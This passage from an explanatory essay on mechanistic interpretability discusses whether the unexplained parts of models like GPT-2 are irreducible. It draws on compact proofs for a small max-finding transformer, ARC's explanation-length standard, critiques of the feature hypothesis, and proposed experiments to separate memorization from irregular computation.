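The full pattern makes one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, so one half is always TRUE, and the output is too. The pattern of NOT gates was almost useless until someone noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Anyone who stopped before that might have concluded that the last 91 bits were irreducible.

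Under this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total. A full understanding can also be long. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) defines it as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. If the capacity estimate roughly indicates that number for GPT-2 small, a full explanation might run to tens of megabytes.

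The same post shows how difficult this is even for tiny networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For a network with 10 parameters and sequences of two numbers, ARC has an explanation that takes about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard. The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. They could not fully explain one with 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do (one tracks the largest number so far), but most of the others have dense connections and no obvious role.

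ARC's researchers also hand-built a network that does the same task with 99% accuracy, using 22 neurons whose purpose they know. So the task has a short solution, but the trained network may not use it. GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the trained network they could not explain.

### Noise that blocks short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, trying to prove how accurate a small transformer is without running it on every input. The model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. The researchers trained 151 such models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

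| Proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Split the model into separate paths and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. Understanding the mechanism made the proofs far shorter, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much less.

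Noise was a large part of the problem. Several of the model's matrices are close to a very simple form, with small leftovers that have no visible pattern. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel, but a proof must cover the worst way they could combine. Suppose 100 leftovers each shift a logit up or down by 0.1. If their directions are random, the total shift is typically about 1, but it could be as large as 10. A model whose correct answer leads by 3 will almost always be right, but a proof based only on the sizes of the leftovers can't guarantee it. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

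ARC argues that proof is the wrong standard and proposes treating leftovers as random until someone points out structure in them. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, but it is a sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. On the same small model, ARC's approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

Whether noise has a short explanation depends on what people want to predict. Knowing only its overall size may be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but predicting the exact output on every input could require every number in the noise. Similarly, an explanation of GPT-2's average loss might be much shorter than one that reproduces its individual predictions.

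### Is every part of an activation a feature?

SAEs rest on the idea that activations are made of features. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned how far this goes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay. The strong hypothesis combines two claims. One is that everything the network computes with takes the form of directions in its activations, and the other is that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith's case against this runs roughly as follows:

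1. Researchers have found many directions that represent recognizable features, but this shows only that some of what a network represents takes this form.
2. A system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may prefer one move to another without storing a reason for the preference anywhere.
3. Some knowledge has to work this way. If a network looks up an internal rule for how knights move, something still has to apply the rule, and that cannot always be another stored rule.
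4. Even a quantity that the network does store may mean nothing by itself. A program that counts its passes through a loop keeps a number that makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

It follows that a complete catalogue of features could still leave out part of how the model works.

The argument about applying rules is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what activations contain. The unstored knowledge could be entirely in the weights, with only features in the activations. Activations would contain something else only if the computation also left behind intermediate values that have no meaning of their own. This is plausible, since every layer writes its results into the residual stream, but Smith gives no example from GPT-2. The nonlinear error in Gemma 2 might be an example, or the SAE might have introduced it.

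In the comments below the essay, one reader pointed out that current methods cannot tell a feature that people fail to recognize from something that is not a feature. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that did not fit the model of single directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and cited work on features with more than one dimension. That work counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but a feature that is not a single direction can still have a short explanation. A circle, for example, is easy to describe. Smith later wrote that the title should have been more confident and said that the hypothesis "is wrong".

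### Could a better basis turn the noise into structure?

New methods have several times found short explanations where earlier methods had not. Researchers studying networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) had explained most of one such model but treated its MLP as a black box. Later work described the MLP by listing its output for every possible input, which was accurate but no shorter than the MLP itself. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) then found a rule that could replace the list: the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one slice. Cammarata similarly argues that neurons are readable, based on a common theme in neurons that others had taken for arbitrary mixtures.

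These successes are a good reason not to call the unexplained part of GPT-2 irreducible yet. They are weaker evidence that all of it has structure, because researchers are more likely to publish a pattern than a failure to find one. Any new basis also has limits. In any fixed language, fewer than one in 500 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. GPT-2's weights are not a random string, since training shaped them. But if the model has memorized a thousand unrelated phone numbers, a better basis may show where they are stored without making them any more predictable.

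### A long list or a computation without regularity?

Computation without regularity is a much more serious obstacle to explanation than a long list of phone numbers, where each entry makes sense by itself. Suppose an output depends on 20 yes-or-no inputs. If each input raises or lowers the output by a fixed amount, 20 facts describe the whole computation. But if every combination of inputs has its own unrelated result, a full description needs 1,048,576 entries, and knowing half of them does not help predict the rest.

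Models' recall of memorized facts may resist a short explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, then considered what kinds of explanation are possible for pure memorization. An athlete's name usually gives no clue to the sport, so the steps between the two don't have to be meaningful. The list of athletes and sports could be easy to read even if the weights that look them up are hard to interpret.

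Several experiments could help to tell these cases apart in GPT-2:

- **Compare models trained on different text.** *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) did this to separate memorization from good prediction. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, correctly completed 40% of a set of test examples, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%. Most of the difference probably comes from memorization. For GPT-2, the test would need passages from its own training text and a similar model that had never seen them.
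- **Remove small pieces of the remainder.** If the remainder is a list, each removal should damage a few related facts and leave other predictions alone. If it is an irregular computation, the damage should be scattered and should change unpredictably when researchers remove two pieces together.
- **Rephrase the input.** A stored fact should often survive a change of wording, so a description such as "knows that this player plays baseball" should keep working. A description of an irregular computation would tend to fail on new sentences.
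- **Train the model again from a different random start.** Facts that are common in the training text should reappear in most runs, while accidents of one run should not. An accident could still matter to the model that has it.

None of these tests would prove that a short explanation is impossible, but consistent results could show which kind of remainder is more common. Pythia is easier to start with because its training text is public and its training runs were repeated.
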